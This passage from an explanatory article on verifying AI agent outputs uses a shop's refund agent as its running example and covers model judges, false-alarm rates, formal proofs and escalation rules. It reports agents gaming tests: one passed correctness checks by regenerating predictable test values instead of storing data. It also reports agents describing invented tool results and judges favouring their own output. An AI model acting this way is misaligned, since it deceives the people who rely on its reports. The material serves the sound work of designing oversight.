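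For the last two checks, the shop has no field to compare with. It can search the message for "broken", but that would also match "I was afraid it would arrive broken, but it's lovely". It can also require the model to quote the sentence that reports the damage, then use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation is in the message. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood.

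In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules caught every formal error in a set of tool calls. A helper model caught 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the model. An example of such an error is entering "Apple Inc." where a tool needs the stock symbol AAPL.

### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge reads an output and decides whether it is good enough. Developers often test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

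*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often the two agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each approve 80% of replies. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies by chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, *κ* is only about 0.69.

Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on 100 runs that three people had labelled. Agreement with their labels (*κ*) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Rewording the prompt could change a single judge's *κ* by 0.23 to 0.39, so a test result for one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

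Agreement with people is also the wrong target if the people lack the facts. Gurram's labellers agreed closely with one another, but they saw only descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", not the weather data. They disagreed with the four-part check on 18 runs. The recomputed data supported the check in 16 of these and the labellers in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result instead.

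A panel of three judges made a similar mistake. When Gurram inserted wrong arguments, errors rose by 22 percentage points, but the panel detected a rise of only 2.5. If the shop had relied on such a panel after changing its prompt, it could have missed a serious decline. Its own labellers and judges should therefore see the order and refund record as well as the conversation.

Judges are more accurate when they have better evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the tool results and had it write a checklist for each task. It correctly classified 96.7% of successful runs and 87.5% of failed ones.

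A second model doesn't help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding reviewing agents can't eliminate the risk when they all rely on the same incomplete documents. If the shop's written policy doesn't mention that a recalled kettle needs a safety notice, the agent will leave the notice out and the judge will approve the reply. Giving the judge the recall list would help more than switching to a judge from another company.

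Judges may also favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Gurram, by contrast, found no general preference among judges for models from their own company. GPT-4o was slightly more lenient towards its own runs, but there were only 50.

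The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch's include graphic design and research planning (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), where people can reasonably disagree about what makes the work good, while Gurram's had one right answer. The shop should be most careful about self-preference when it asks a model to compare two drafts of a letter, and could use a judge model from another developer that isn't told who wrote each draft.

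### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily replies are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Wrong replies caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Wrong replies missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The checker is fairly accurate, but good replies outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so most of its flags are false alarms. To make half the flags correct, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

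A second checker with the same accuracy can help, but the result depends on how the shop combines them. If their errors are independent:

| Rule | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Flag if either checker objects | 99 | 1 | 965 | 9% |
| Flag only if both object | 81 | 19 | 25 | 77% |

If both checkers make exactly the same errors, the second and third rows will match the first. Two models that read the same evidence will probably be somewhere in between, so the shop should measure how much their errors overlap on known cases before paying for a second checker.

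Better fixed rules also lower the share of the judge's flags that are correct. If the rules catch 60 of the 100 wrong replies first, the judge catches 36 of the remaining 40 and still raises 495 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. The better rules are still an improvement, because the number of missed errors falls from ten to four.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the shop does with flagged replies. If it rejects them all automatically, 495 customers a day lose a good answer. If staff review them at the 33.2 seconds per case that Hossain and colleagues measured, 585 flags take about 5.4 hours. At €30 an hour, each review costs about €0.28. If a wrong reply costs €10 to put right, one correct flag in 36 would cover the cost of the reviews, provided staff recognise the error.

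The shop also has to measure what the checker misses. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged replies are wrong, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none. Testing the checker on replies with known errors is much faster, as it was for the human reviewers.

### What tests and proofs can establish

An output is much easier to check when someone can write an exact specification for it. If an agent writes a function that calculates refunds, for example, tests can check that it pays €50 and rejects €50.01. A formal proof can cover every possible input.

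Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a formal statement that the program doesn't crash on any input up to 64 MB, and Claude wrote a proof. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them all or trust Claude, because a proof checker called Rocq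 verifies every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

A proof checker is the strongest available way to check a model's output. It rejects every faulty proof, however often the model produces one, so it is an established control for whatever property the specification states.

The specification here was narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover those 239 entry points in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. An image library could meet them and still turn every photograph upside down. But proofs can also cover whether output is correct. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, conforms to its published standard. That was possible because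 people had already agreed on a precise description of the right output.

The shop could use this approach for its hard budget. In TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave over time, the rule might be:

```
[](paid_last_24h <= 2000)
```

The symbol `[]` means "always". A proof could show that the rule holds for every possible sequence of requests, crashes and retries in a model of the refund service. The shop would then have to show that its code matches the model.

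### Why a proof can still miss the purpose

Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that a proof alone cannot close. The first is between the written requirements and what people want. For example, the coffee-machine fraud could still happen despite a correct proof that no single refund exceeds €50.

The second gap is between the environment a proof assumes and the real one. For example, a proof that retries never cause a duplicate payment might assume that idempotency keys never expire. That proof doesn't apply if the provider deletes them.

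An agent can exploit both gaps at once. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data, which nobody had thought to list as a requirement. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again when asked.

People often work out what they need only after seeing a result they don't want. In another example from Krentsel and colleagues, a shop might realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has refunded more than €1,000. They therefore recommend using evidence from real operation to keep revising the requirements, with people making the important decisions.

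Practitioners of formal verification have made the same point about the current enthusiasm for it. After a developer at Anthropic reported that Claude had fixed 16 problems by translating code into formal languages, Tolmach and Klaus welcomed the result in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) but pointed out that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts. But Wayne, who teaches and promotes TLA+, also warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that verification needs a stated property and that TLA+ can't express some properties.

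An agent's output is often hard to check because it depends on a step that only a model can do. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each step in an agent's workflow receives what it needs from earlier steps, assuming that every model step does its job. In the shop, the proof could show that the refund step never runs before the message-reading step has returned "yes" or "no", but not that "yes" is the right answer. When a condition is stated only in words, Lean4Agent falls back on a model to judge whether it is met.

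The proof is still useful for finding badly designed workflows. In tests on programming and understanding research papers, workflows that passed verification did about 12% better on average than those that failed. A specification of what the customer wanted would have to be different for every customer, and usually only the customer could write it.

### Block, retry, escalate or abstain

The right response depends on which check failed and on who can supply the missing information:

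| What failed | Response |
|---|---|
| Syntax or schema | Retry up to twice with the error message, then send the case to staff |
| Permitted value or database condition | Block the call, return the failed condition and current value, and allow one new proposal |
| Order database unavailable | Abstain: make no refund and tell the customer that the answer will take longer |
| No support in the message | Ask the customer what was wrong, or escalate to staff |
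| Unclear whether the customer wants money or a new kettle | Ask the customer |
| Judge flags the reply | Hold the reply for staff |
| A question the shop has no evidence to answer | Abstain and pass the question to someone who can find out |

An easily overlooked option is to ask the customer. They know best what they want, though they may be unreliable about whether the kettle is broken.

Retries are safe when a fixed rule decides whether the new attempt passes. They are riskier with a model judge. Suppose the model makes a new wrong attempt each time and the judge has a 10% chance of missing each one. After five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

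1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The shop would then be using the judge's verdicts to search for a wrong reply that the judge accepts, so one rejection should be enough to send the case to a person.

Abstaining needs its own test, because any system can give fewer wrong answers by answering less often. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks that the four-part check could score. Without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. Part of the shortfall was chance variation between runs, but the monitor also mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported values.

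The shop should compare its own rule with random withholding in the same way. If the rule does no better, the shop should fix or remove it, because it makes customers wait without any benefit.
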